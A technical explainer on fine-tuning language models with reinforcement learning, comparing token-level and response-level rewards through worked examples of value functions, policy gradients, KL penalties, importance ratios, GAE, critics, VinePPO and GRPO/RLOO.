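# Token-level Q-learning and clipped probability-ratio updates for fine-tuning language models, and the token-level rewards they are said to need

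## Writing a response as a series of token choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model that already writes fluently towards text that people prefer. The model responds to a prompt, a person or a program scores the response, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of post-training, the steps that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

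A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. A response of 500 tokens therefore involves 500 choices, but it usually receives a single score for the complete text.

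Two families of methods train at the level of individual token choices. One, Q-learning, learns a value for each candidate token. The other, which includes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), weights each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. People often say that these methods need a separate reward for every token and a record of the probabilities with which the training text was generated. Whether they do depends on some distinctions that are easy to miss, mainly the one between a reward and a value.

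In classic RLHF the score comes from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Developers train it on comparisons. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training fits the network to the formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. For mathematics and code, developers often drop the learned model and simply check the answer or run the tests, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe. Both routes typically yield a response-level reward, one number for the whole text.

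### One action or many

There are two standard ways to describe this situation. In one, the model acts once per prompt. The whole response is the action, r(x, y) is its reward, and the episode ends. This is called a contextual bandit problem. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where a player pulls a lever and immediately learns the payout, and "contextual" means that the best lever depends on the prompt.

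The other description treats each token as an action. Yang and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of sequential decisions. The state s_t is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action a_t is the next token. The next state is the old state with that token appended, so the only randomness comes from the policy π_θ(a_t | s_t), which is the language model with parameters θ. The reward is typically zero at every step except the last, where it is the score for the whole response. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, but for language models γ is commonly 1, so the final score counts in full at every earlier step.

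Both descriptions assign the same probability to the same text, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over tokens. A good deal of the mathematics below rests on that one step.

Because the two views share so much, some researchers doubt that the token view adds anything. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that partial responses have no true rewards of their own, so treating the entire generation as a single action is more appropriate and more efficient. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained. In that setup, the state is only the list of past actions, and training spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens, so the paper argues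 that the sequential problem reduces to a contextual bandit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had already noted "an interesting contradiction" in classic RLHF, where developers fit the reward model to whole responses, as in a bandit problem, but then estimate values and optimize per token.

These objections seem right about rewards but are weaker against token-level values, which can differ from token to token even when every reward except the last is zero.

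The natural unit of action is also less obvious when a conversation has several turns. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that the token-level state must then include whatever the user or the environment sends back, so the next state is no longer certain. The paper favors treating a whole turn as one action. Most of what follows concerns a single response to a single prompt, where this complication does not arise.

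### Values and advantages in a two-token example

In a simple example, a policy writes responses of exactly two tokens, each either red or blue. The first token is red with probability 0.5. The second is red with probability 0.8 if the first was red, and with probability 0.2 if the first was blue. A response scores 1 if its second token is red and 0 otherwise, so the first token affects the score only by changing the probability that the second is red.

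The return from some point in a response is the total reward still to come. With one reward at the end and no discounting, the return is just the final score. The value V of a partial response is the expected return if the policy carries on from there:

- After red, V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.
- After blue, V = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.
- At the start, V = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after adding a particular token a to the partial response s. Lambert notes that because appending a token is deterministic, Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the longer text. Choosing red first brings a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a value of 0.8, so its Q-value is 0.8. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

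| Position | Token | Probability | Reward | Q | V before the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| First | blue | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Second, after red | red | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Second, after red | blue | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Second, after blue | red | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Second, after blue | blue | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

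The first token earns a reward of 0 whether it is red or blue, but its advantage is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on the colour. A red second token always earns a reward of 1, but its advantage is small after a red first token, where the policy already chooses red with probability 0.8, and large after a blue one. At each decision point, the advantages average to zero under the policy (after red, 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0).

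All of these quantities depend on the policy as well as the scoring rule. If training changed the policy so that the second token was red half the time regardless of the first, the first token's advantage would fall to zero, even though the scoring rule had not changed.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use the name "Zero-Reward Assumption" for the practice of putting zero reward on every token but the last. They find it intuitively wrong, since a person can usually grasp the core of a response after reading the first eighty percent. This is a fair objection to where the reward is placed, but the value, or expected score, can change before any reward arrives. In the example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as soon as the model picks red as the first token.

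A real model has far too many possible continuations for anyone to work out V by hand. PPO estimates V with a trained network called the critic. Some other methods don't use a critic.

Discounting with γ = 0.95 would lower the first token's Q-values from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.76 and 0.19, and shrink its advantages to ±0.285. Lambert sees no principled reason to discount when the score applies to the response as a whole, and γ = 1 remains the convention. However, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) offers some evidence for discounting. On a task built from IMDB film reviews, training with γ = 1 gave markedly less natural text than γ = 0.95, at about the same sentiment score. This is only one task with 2022 models, but it suggests that the choice of γ can affect the text a model learns to produce.

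### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected score J(θ). The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. In words: sample a response from the current policy; for each token, find the direction that would make that token more probable in its context; step along that direction in proportion to the token's advantage, and backwards if the advantage is negative; average over many responses. In symbols,

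∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where E is the average over responses from π_θ and the sum runs over the tokens of a response.

The derivation is short, and Lambert gives it in full. For a given prompt, J is the sum over all possible responses of probability times score, and only the probabilities depend on θ. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient of that sum is itself an average over sampled responses:

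∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ].

The log-probability of the response is a sum over tokens, so each token's ∇ log π term is multiplied by the same weight, r(x, y). Averaged over everything that could follow a given token, that weight is Q(s_t, a_t). Subtracting a quantity that depends only on the state doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 and the probability-weighted sum of their ∇ log π terms is therefore zero. Subtracting V(s_t) from Q(s_t, a_t) gives the advantage. Lambert lists several other weights that can be used instead, but in theory an accurate advantage gives the least noise.

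The red-and-blue policy makes it possible to check the formula. Let a single parameter θ control the first token, with the probability of red equal to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so that p = 0.5 at θ = 0. Raising θ makes red more probable: the derivative of log π is +0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue. The formula then gives

0.5 × (+0.3) × (+0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.15.

Calculating the slope directly gives the same result. The expected score is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, and p rises by 0.25 per unit of θ, so the slope is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Training would therefore make a red first token more likely, even though the scoring rule does not use the first token.

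### The KL penalty

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint tends to deteriorate. Ahmadian and colleagues call the usual remedy crucial, because without it the model's text loses coherence. The remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a frozen reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

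E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over responses from π_θ, of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The weight β sets how expensive it is to drift.

The logarithm again splits into a sum over tokens, so the penalty for diverging from the reference policy does too. Suppose β = 0.1, and training has raised the probability of a red first token from the reference policy's 0.5 to 0.6. The penalty for writing red is then 0.1 × log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.018, and the penalty for writing blue is about −0.022. Weighted by the new probabilities, the average penalty is about 0.002, and this average is never negative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that the total divergence is the same whether one treats generation as a single action or token by token.

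Ordinary RLHF with PPO therefore often gives every token a nonzero reward. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, each token receives its share of the KL penalty, and the end-of-sequence token also receives the reward model's score. One could cite this as evidence that PPO uses token-level rewards, but the penalty only measures distance from the starting model, not whether a token helped the response. Many recent training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty, according to Lambert.

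### Learning from another policy's responses

The policy-gradient formula averages over responses from the current policy, but after one update, the existing responses come from a slightly different policy. Generating new responses for every update takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several steps on the same batch. In other cases, the data come from another model or from a log that somebody else collected.

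A log of responses from the red-and-blue policy illustrates the problem. On average, 40% of the responses are red-red, 40% are blue-blue, 10% are red-blue and 10% are blue-red. Now consider a new policy that starts with red 90% of the time and chooses the second token as before. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The plain average of the scores in the log is only 0.5, because too few of the logged responses begin with red.

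The correction is to weight each logged response by how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, state the general identity, a classic result in control and statistics. With π_old for the policy that generated the data, it reads

E under π_θ of r(x, y) = E under π_old of [ π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ] × r(x, y).

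The denominator, called the propensity, is the probability that the sampling policy produced the recorded response. The whole fraction is called the importance ratio. In the log, responses that begin with red have a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and those that begin with blue have a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Only red-red and blue-red have nonzero scores, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is the correct value.

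Besides the text and scores, this correction requires the old policy's token probabilities, such as the 0.5 probability with which it chose red. These come either from a record made at the time or from running the old policy again. No weighting can make up for responses that the old policy would never write. The ratios can also be large, which Mukherjee and colleagues name as the main difficulty. They describe clipping, a limit on how far a token's ratio can usefully move from 1, as the key idea in both PPO and GRPO. When the responses come from the current policy, every ratio is exactly 1 and the correction doesn't change the average.

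Training involves three policies. The policy being trained is π_θ. The sampling policy, π_old, produced the responses and supplies the propensities. The KL penalty discourages π_θ from moving away from the reference policy, π_ref. It is easy to confuse π_old with π_ref, but Ahmadian and colleagues note that they are not the same. The distinction matters for record-keeping because a copy of the reference model is not enough to recover the propensities for someone else's log.

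### What "need" could mean

Mukherjee and colleagues train assistants to ask clarifying questions. In their set-up, an action is a whole conversational turn and the reward covers the whole conversation, but they switch to tokens to compare their method with what they call classic approaches. They write that those approaches "require token-level rewards or reward models". They add that the formulas these approaches maximize contain importance ratios, so training depends on propensities. Their alternative, reward-weighted fine-tuning, avoids both token-level rewards and importance ratios. They direct these criticisms at PPO, GRPO and Q-SFT, a Q-learning method for language models. They ran no experiments against any of the three, partly because, they say, implementing them requires token-level reward models.

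The part of the claim about propensities is at least clear as a description of formulas, but the part about rewards is ambiguous. Grammatically, "token-level" might apply only to "rewards". The claim would then be much milder, because an ordinary reward model for whole responses would meet the requirement. The later remark about implementation suggests the stronger reading, but even then "require" can mean at least three things.

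The claim that a method needs token-level rewards could mean that it needs a number for each token. This is true but mostly uninformative, because any method that trains on text multiplies each token's gradient by some number. Reward-weighted fine-tuning, for example, uses the same score for every token of the conversation's responses. In the two-token example, the numbers could be the advantages, +0.3 and +0.2 for red-red, which came from a single score per response and the policy's own probabilities.

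A reward for each token is a different requirement, and how hard it is to meet depends on what counts as a reward. If the formula only needs a value for each token, the first token can get 0 and the second can get the score. *ShiQ* (2025), which develops a Q-learning-style method, first assumes a reward for every token, then notes that someone with only a sequence-level reward can set γ = 1 and define the token-level reward from it. The requirement would be much harder to meet if a person or a program had to judge each token separately.

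PPO in its usual form works without a model that predicts such judgements, meaning a trained network that reads a partial response and outputs how much the latest token contributed. Researchers do build these models, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues that training benefits from replacing the single reward for a whole response with token-wise reward functions. PPO does have a critic, which one could easily mistake for a token-level reward model because it also outputs a number at every token. Those numbers are forecasts of the one final score. For the red-and-blue policy, a perfect critic would output 0.5 at the start and then 0.8 or 0.2. Developers can train the critic on the final score alone.

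## How one score for a response becomes a signal for every token

PPO multiplies each token's update by an advantage, but a reward model gives only one score per response. To get an advantage for each token, the standard method first assigns every token a reward, mostly as bookkeeping, and then combines those rewards with the critic's predictions.

### Filling in the rewards

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write out the version they used to train a 13-billion-parameter assistant. With s_t for the prompt plus everything before token t, and T for the last token, the rewards are

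r_t = −β log( π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) for t < T,

r_T = −β log( π_θ(y_T | s_T) / π_ref(y_T | s_T) ) + r(x, y).

The logarithmic term is the token's KL charge. *DPO Meets PPO* describes the same layout in OpenRLHF and TRL, two open-source training libraries.

In the earlier KL example, the response "blue red" would get a reward of about +0.022 for its first token and a reward of 1, the response's score, for its second.

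Responses that hit the length limit need a separate rule because they stop without an end-of-sequence token. Ivison and colleagues give them a large negative reward, such as −10. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, using the critic's estimate of what the response would have earned had it continued. Using a model's own estimate of later value in place of an observed reward is called bootstrapping.

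To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below set β to 0, which removes the KL penalties. When β is above 0, the critic predicts the score minus the penalties still to come.

### From rewards to advantages

The remaining difficulty is a long-standing one in reinforcement learning, called the credit assignment problem. An action may affect the reward only much later, so it is hard to tell which actions deserve the credit. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem for simulated robots learning to run and stand up, in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Their estimator, GAE, later became the usual choice for PPO on language models.

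GAE starts from the one-step residual,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Here V(s_t) is the critic's forecast before token t and V(s_{t+1}) is its forecast afterwards. Once the response has ended, the forecast is 0. With γ = 1 and no reward at this position, the residual is simply the change in the forecast. The estimated advantage is a weighted sum of this residual and all later ones:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

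The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much later residuals count. The software computes the estimates in one pass, working backwards from the last token with Â_t = δ_t + γλ Â_{t+1}.

At λ = 0, only the first term remains, and the token gets credit for the immediate change in the forecast. At λ = 1, with γ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the total reward from token t onwards minus V(s_t). Without KL penalties, that is the final score minus the critic's forecast before the token.

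In the red-and-blue example, an exact critic outputs 0.5 at the start and 0.2 after a blue first token. The response "blue red" scores 1, so its residuals are

δ₁ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3,

δ₂ = 1 + 0 − 0.2 = +0.8.

The first token's estimated advantage is therefore −0.3 + 0.8λ. At λ = 0 it is −0.3, which matches the true advantage of blue, and the update makes the token less likely. At λ = 1 it is +0.5, and the update makes the same token more likely.

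The +0.5 looks like a mistake, but it is only a noisy estimate. This response began badly and got lucky, since red follows blue only 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time the second token is blue, the score is 0, and the first token's estimate at λ = 1 is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The average over continuations is

0.2 × (+0.5) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3,

so the true advantage comes back. With an exact critic, the average is −0.3 at every λ, and only the spread differs. The standard deviation is 0.4λ, which is zero at λ = 0 and 0.4 at λ = 1.

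Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models, and Ivison and colleagues used it with γ = 1. In the example, that setting gives the first token +0.46, so common practice is close to the noisy end. People lower λ but not γ because, as Schulman and colleagues point out, γ < 1 biases the gradient however good the critic is, while λ < 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate.

They also interpret the formula as reward shaping, which treats the residuals themselves as a new set of rewards. For "blue red" these shaped rewards are −0.3 and +0.8, which add up to 0.5, the score minus the critic's initial forecast. Under this interpretation, PPO does train on informative rewards for every token, but it uses the critic to compute them from the response-level score, so nobody has to supply them.

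### What happens when the critic is wrong

Setting λ = 0 makes sense if the critic is exact, but real critics are approximate and can be poor at the start of training. Suppose the critic outputs 0 everywhere. At λ = 0, the first token's residual is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, whatever its colour and whatever the final score, so it gets no signal. Only the second token gets the score.

A critic can also be worse than no critic at all. The table includes one that mixes up the two partial responses, giving 0.2 after red and 0.8 after blue. The table shows the first token's estimated advantage, averaged over continuations, and the resulting slope for θ, the parameter that controls the first token. The true slope, calculated directly, is 0.15.

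| Critic | λ | Red first | Blue first | Slope for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Exact | 1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 everywhere | 1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.15 |
| Red and blue swapped | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.15 |
| Red and blue swapped | 1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

At λ = 1 the slope is right with all three critics. The critic then affects the first token's estimate only through V(s_t), its forecast before the token, and subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the token leaves the average gradient unchanged. At λ = 0 the critic is the only source of information about the first token, so its errors go directly into the update. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias more harmful than noise. More samples average out noise, but with a biased gradient, training can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

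The default λ of 0.95 is riskier for long responses than a two-token example suggests. If the critic outputs the same number c everywhere, every residual except the last is zero, and the token k places before the end receives 0.95^k times (score − c). That factor is about a half at 14 tokens from the end, 0.006 at 100 tokens, and less than one hundred-billionth at the first token of a 500-token response. So in a long response, PPO at λ = 0.95 relies heavily on its critic to get any signal to the early tokens.

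How quickly early positions benefit from the critic's training depends on the target it is fitted to. Ivison and colleagues describe fitting it to the actual return, so it can learn about every position from the first batch. Lambert's sample code instead uses Â_t + V(s_t) as the target. At λ = 0 this reduces to r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), so a critic that starts at zero initially learns only about the position just before the last token, and learns about earlier positions only in later updates. Experiments are needed to show how well critics work in practice and whether averages over groups of responses can replace them.

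None of this requires a reward for each token. PPO depends on a good critic because it uses λ < 1 to reduce noise. At λ = 1, even a bad critic leaves the average gradient unchanged.

### What if the tokens really do earn rewards?

The construction still puts the entire score on the last token. In what they call the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, He and colleagues prove that, on average, this doesn't cause a method to learn the wrong thing. They nevertheless find the placement intuitively wrong. The useful idea might, for example, be in the third sentence of a response, with the rest being padding.

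Suppose every token earns a true reward r_t that nobody can observe, and the response's score R is the sum of these rewards. If someone knew them, the natural weight for token t would be the reward from that token onwards, G_t = r_t + … + r_T. In practice, only R is available. Now split the score at token t:

R = C_t + G_t, where C_t = r₁ + … + r_{t−1}.

C_t is the reward earned before token t, so it doesn't depend on which token comes next. Like the V(s_t) subtracted in the policy gradient, it therefore adds nothing on average:

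C_t Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) ∇ log π_θ(a | s_t) = C_t ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) = C_t ∇1 = 0.

So weighting token t by R gives the same expected gradient as weighting it by G_t, and we don't need to know the hidden rewards. He et al. also allow γ below 1, provided the score is the sum of the hidden rewards discounted by γ.

It is easy to check this with numbers. Suppose a hidden judge awards 0.4 for a red first token. To match the known scores, a second token that follows it must then earn 0.6 if it is red and −0.4 if it is blue. Let a parameter φ control the second token after red in the same way that θ controls the first. At a probability of 0.8, the derivative of log π is +0.2 for red and −0.8 for blue. The judge's rewards give a slope of

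0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.4) × (−0.8) = 0.16,

and the plain score gives

0.8 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 × (−0.8) = 0.16.

Any other way of dividing the score among the tokens would give the same expected gradient as the true division. For example, the last token could get the whole score and every other token zero.

The mathematics was already known. Shen and colleagues use the same argument in reverse to justify dropping past rewards from a token's weight, and Schulman and colleagues' 2015 paper lists valid weights, starting with the total reward of the trajectory. The contribution of He and colleagues is to apply the argument to a current dispute about language models. They conclude that PPO, GRPO and similar methods have "the capability of token-level modeling", by which they mean that the gradient estimate is unbiased.

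That use of the phrase is broad, because an algorithm can qualify while giving every token of a response the same weight, which the paper calls "sort of counter-intuitive". In "blue red", both tokens would get a weight of 1. The difference between first tokens appears only over many responses, where blue averages 0.2 and red averages 0.8.

### How much the theorem leaves open

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each independently good or bad with equal probability, and its score is the number of good tokens. If the last token is weighted by the full score, its signal combines its own contribution, 0 or 1, with the total from the other 99 tokens, which has a standard deviation of about 5. Measuring that one token's value with a standard error of 0.5 would take around 400 responses. If each token's reward were visible, the last token would be weighted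 only by its own 0 or 1.

A good critic can recover most of the information about individual tokens that the single score leaves out. In this example, an exact critic predicts the number of good tokens so far plus half the number of tokens still to come. Its prediction rises by 0.5 after every good token and falls by 0.5 after every bad one, so at λ = 0 each token gets the right advantage even though the whole reward arrives at the end. Training such a critic from final scores is the hard part. In their argument for methods with a critic, He and colleagues assume the values are exact, so the argument doesn't cover the bias of an imperfect critic at λ < 1.

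The proof also requires the tokens to come from the policy that training is updating. Otherwise, the probabilities in the sum don't match the policy inside the logarithm, and the sum is generally no longer zero. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that if each token's term is multiplied by its own importance ratio, the response-level reward can still replace the advantage without bias. However, the result estimates the gradient of a substitute objective, in which the partial responses still come from the old policy and the ratio corrects only the choice of the next token.

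Limiting the ratios breaks the cancellation. Suppose the old policy wrote a red first token with probability 0.5 and the current policy does so with probability 0.9, and every response earns a reward of 1 regardless of content. Such a reward should leave the policy alone. With the full ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, it does:

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.

If the software forces the ratios into the range from 0.8 to 1.2, a cruder rule than PPO's, the result is

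0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.30,

which pushes the policy towards blue for no reason. Han and Hu prove the general point that, once the software regularizes the ratios, adding a constant to every reward can change the importance-weighted gradient. The theorem therefore applies cleanly to the first update on a fresh batch. It is only an approximation for the later, clipped updates that PPO and GRPO often make on the same responses.

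Finally, the theorem assumes that the hidden rewards sum to the score. If a checker marks a faulty step in a solution whose final answer is correct, and the response-level score reflects only the answer, the two signals define different objectives. He and colleagues suggest adding the checker's marks to the response's score, which would preserve the expected gradient without recording where the fault occurred. They suspect that learned token-level rewards, when they help, do so mainly by adding this kind of information rather than by showing where in the response it applies, but they say this needs further experiments.

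### The case for rewards at each step

*DPO Meets PPO* starts from the opposite intuition, arguing that PPO was designed for problems with many steps, which require "a token-wise reward assignment to each step". The paper suggests that PPO underperforms partly because rewards are given for whole responses while optimization is done per token, a mismatch that Rafailov and colleagues also noted.

PPO can run with zero rewards at most steps, so the paper's stronger claim is that token-level rewards make learning more efficient, which it supports with a proposition. Let A be the size of the vocabulary and T the length of the response. Suppose each token's reward is the log-probability that some expert model assigns to it, and the response's score is the sum of these rewards. A learner must find the best response by submitting complete responses and seeing either their total scores or their individual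 token rewards. If it sees only the totals, it may have to try all A^T responses. If it sees the individual rewards, it can find the best response in about A^(ξ+1) trials, provided the expert gives some response a probability of at least A^−ξ.

With two possible tokens, 20 positions and ξ = 4, that is roughly a million trials against 32. The learner saves trials by rejecting responses early. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the running total can never rise, and once it falls below the threshold, the learner can discard every response that begins with the same tokens.

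The proposition doesn't contradict the theorem, even though its token rewards sum to the score, because the theorem is about the average direction of an update and the proposition is about how many responses a learner must see. The proposition does, however, assume an odd learner, which treats all responses as unrelated until it has tried them. A neural network generalizes between similar texts, and RLHF starts from a model that already writes sensible responses. The proposition's token rewards are also unusually informative, because each one already reflects an expert's knowledge of which continuations are good.

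By contrast, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from only the total reward needs no more data than learning from a reward at every step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the observed totals, then gives the filled-in data to any algorithm that requires step rewards. They suggest that if step-by-step supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is a limitation of current algorithms rather than a lack of information in the totals.

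The two results differ largely because they make different assumptions about the data. The learner in *DPO Meets PPO* has to search for a good response, while Jia and colleagues assume a data set that already covers the states and actions a good policy would visit. This assumption is demanding for a language model because the state is the entire text so far. At the last token, covering every state and action means covering every complete response the policy might write. The polynomial factor is also large. The error bound grows with the number of steps to the power of 1.5, which is about 11,000 for 500 tokens, although bounds of this kind are often loose.

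## Estimating each token's advantage in practice

When only the whole response has a score, developers have three main ways to estimate how much each token helped. They can train a critic, have the model finish the same partial response several times and average the scores, or compare the response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. These methods differ a lot in how much compute they need and in how well they tell the tokens of one response apart.

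### Training a critic

A critic is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for each token. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, describe the standard recipe. Developers start from the fine-tuned model or the reward model, then train the critic alongside the policy to predict the return from each position. With one reward at the end and no KL penalty, the loss for a response of T tokens with score R is

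(1/T) Σ_t ½ (V(s_t) − R)².

Every position in a response therefore gets the same target. In the red-and-blue example, "blue red" scores 1, so it pushes the critic's forecast after "blue" towards 1. The critic reaches the correct forecast of 0.2 only because "blue blue", which scores 0, occurs four times as often. This averaging is rarely possible with real responses, because two long responses to the same prompt soon differ. Most partial responses occur only once in the training data, with a single target of 0 or 1, so the critic has to generalize from similar text.

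Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that the critic has to infer from a partial response both what would earn a high score and how the policy is likely to continue. For a math problem, inferring what would earn a high score can amount to solving the problem.

Initializing the critic from the reward model can also cause trouble, because a reward model learns to score complete responses, while a critic must forecast the score of an unfinished one. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a failure of PPO on long reasoning to this mismatch. The critic gives earlier tokens advantages that are too high, and the policy drifts towards shorter responses. The paper proposes value pretraining, in which the policy stays frozen while the critic trains on the policy's responses, and policy updates start only after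 the critic converges. The same method uses two values of λ, 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. *VAPO* (2025) adopts both ideas but adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response.

The critic's starting point seemed to matter less in earlier experiments. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that critics starting from a reward model and from a fine-tuned model converged to similar results, although pretraining the critic made PPO more stable. Those experiments predate training on long chains of reasoning, which probably explains why their results differ from later ones.

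Even a critic that trains normally can be poor at judging individual steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested one with a 7-billion-parameter model on competition math problems from the MATH dataset. They estimated the true value of each partial solution by having the model finish it 256 times. The share of the critic's predictions that fell within 0.05 of that value started low and rose to 65%. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic gave the best one the highest value little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because it had memorized common openings and could rely less on memory later.

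*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. Between two points in a response, the critic's forecast moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 and then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of a correct final answer fell by 0.99 at that step, but the critic's forecast rose by 0.04.

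### Finishing the same response several times

VinePPO keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic with sampling. Software can restart a language model from any partial text by feeding that text back in, which is rarely possible in other reinforcement learning problems. For a partial response s, VinePPO samples K continuations from the current policy and averages their scores:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K.

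The estimated advantage is then r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t), where V̂ is 0 after the response ends. Kazemnejad and colleagues use the extra continuations only to estimate values, not as training examples. The resulting policy gradient is unbiased even when K = 1, and a larger K reduces its noise.

The default is K = 9. In the red-and-blue example, the estimated advantage of a blue first token would then average −0.3. Its standard deviation would be about 0.21, compared with 0.4 for an exact critic at λ = 1.

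Sampling nine continuations at every token would take a great deal of compute, so VinePPO samples them once per reasoning step and gives every token in the step the same advantage. A ten-step solution still needs about 90 extra continuations. The number of extra tokens grows faster than the length of the response, because a longer response has more steps and its continuations are longer on average. If each step is 50 tokens long and each continuation ends where the original response did, a 500-token response needs about 25,000 extra tokens and an 8,000-token response needs about 5.8 million.

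In the experiments, each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 2.8 times fewer updates with the larger model and 9 times fewer with the smaller one, which cut total running time by factors of about 1.5 and 3. It also reached the highest test accuracy of the methods compared, including GRPO and RLOO, on both MATH and the easier GSM8K.

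This is good evidence that better value estimates can help, since both the PPO and VinePPO runs used settings tuned for PPO and differed only in how they estimated values. The time savings may not carry over to current reasoning models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME, a high-school math competition.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

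GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of N responses to the prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and gives the result to every token in that response. RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, averages only the other N − 1 scores:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other scores) / (N − 1).

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, note that including a response's own score biases GRPO's baseline, but only by a constant factor. For N responses, GRPO's centred advantage is (N − 1)/N times RLOO's. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, a successful one gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 from GRPO, which is three quarters of the 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 it gets from RLOO.

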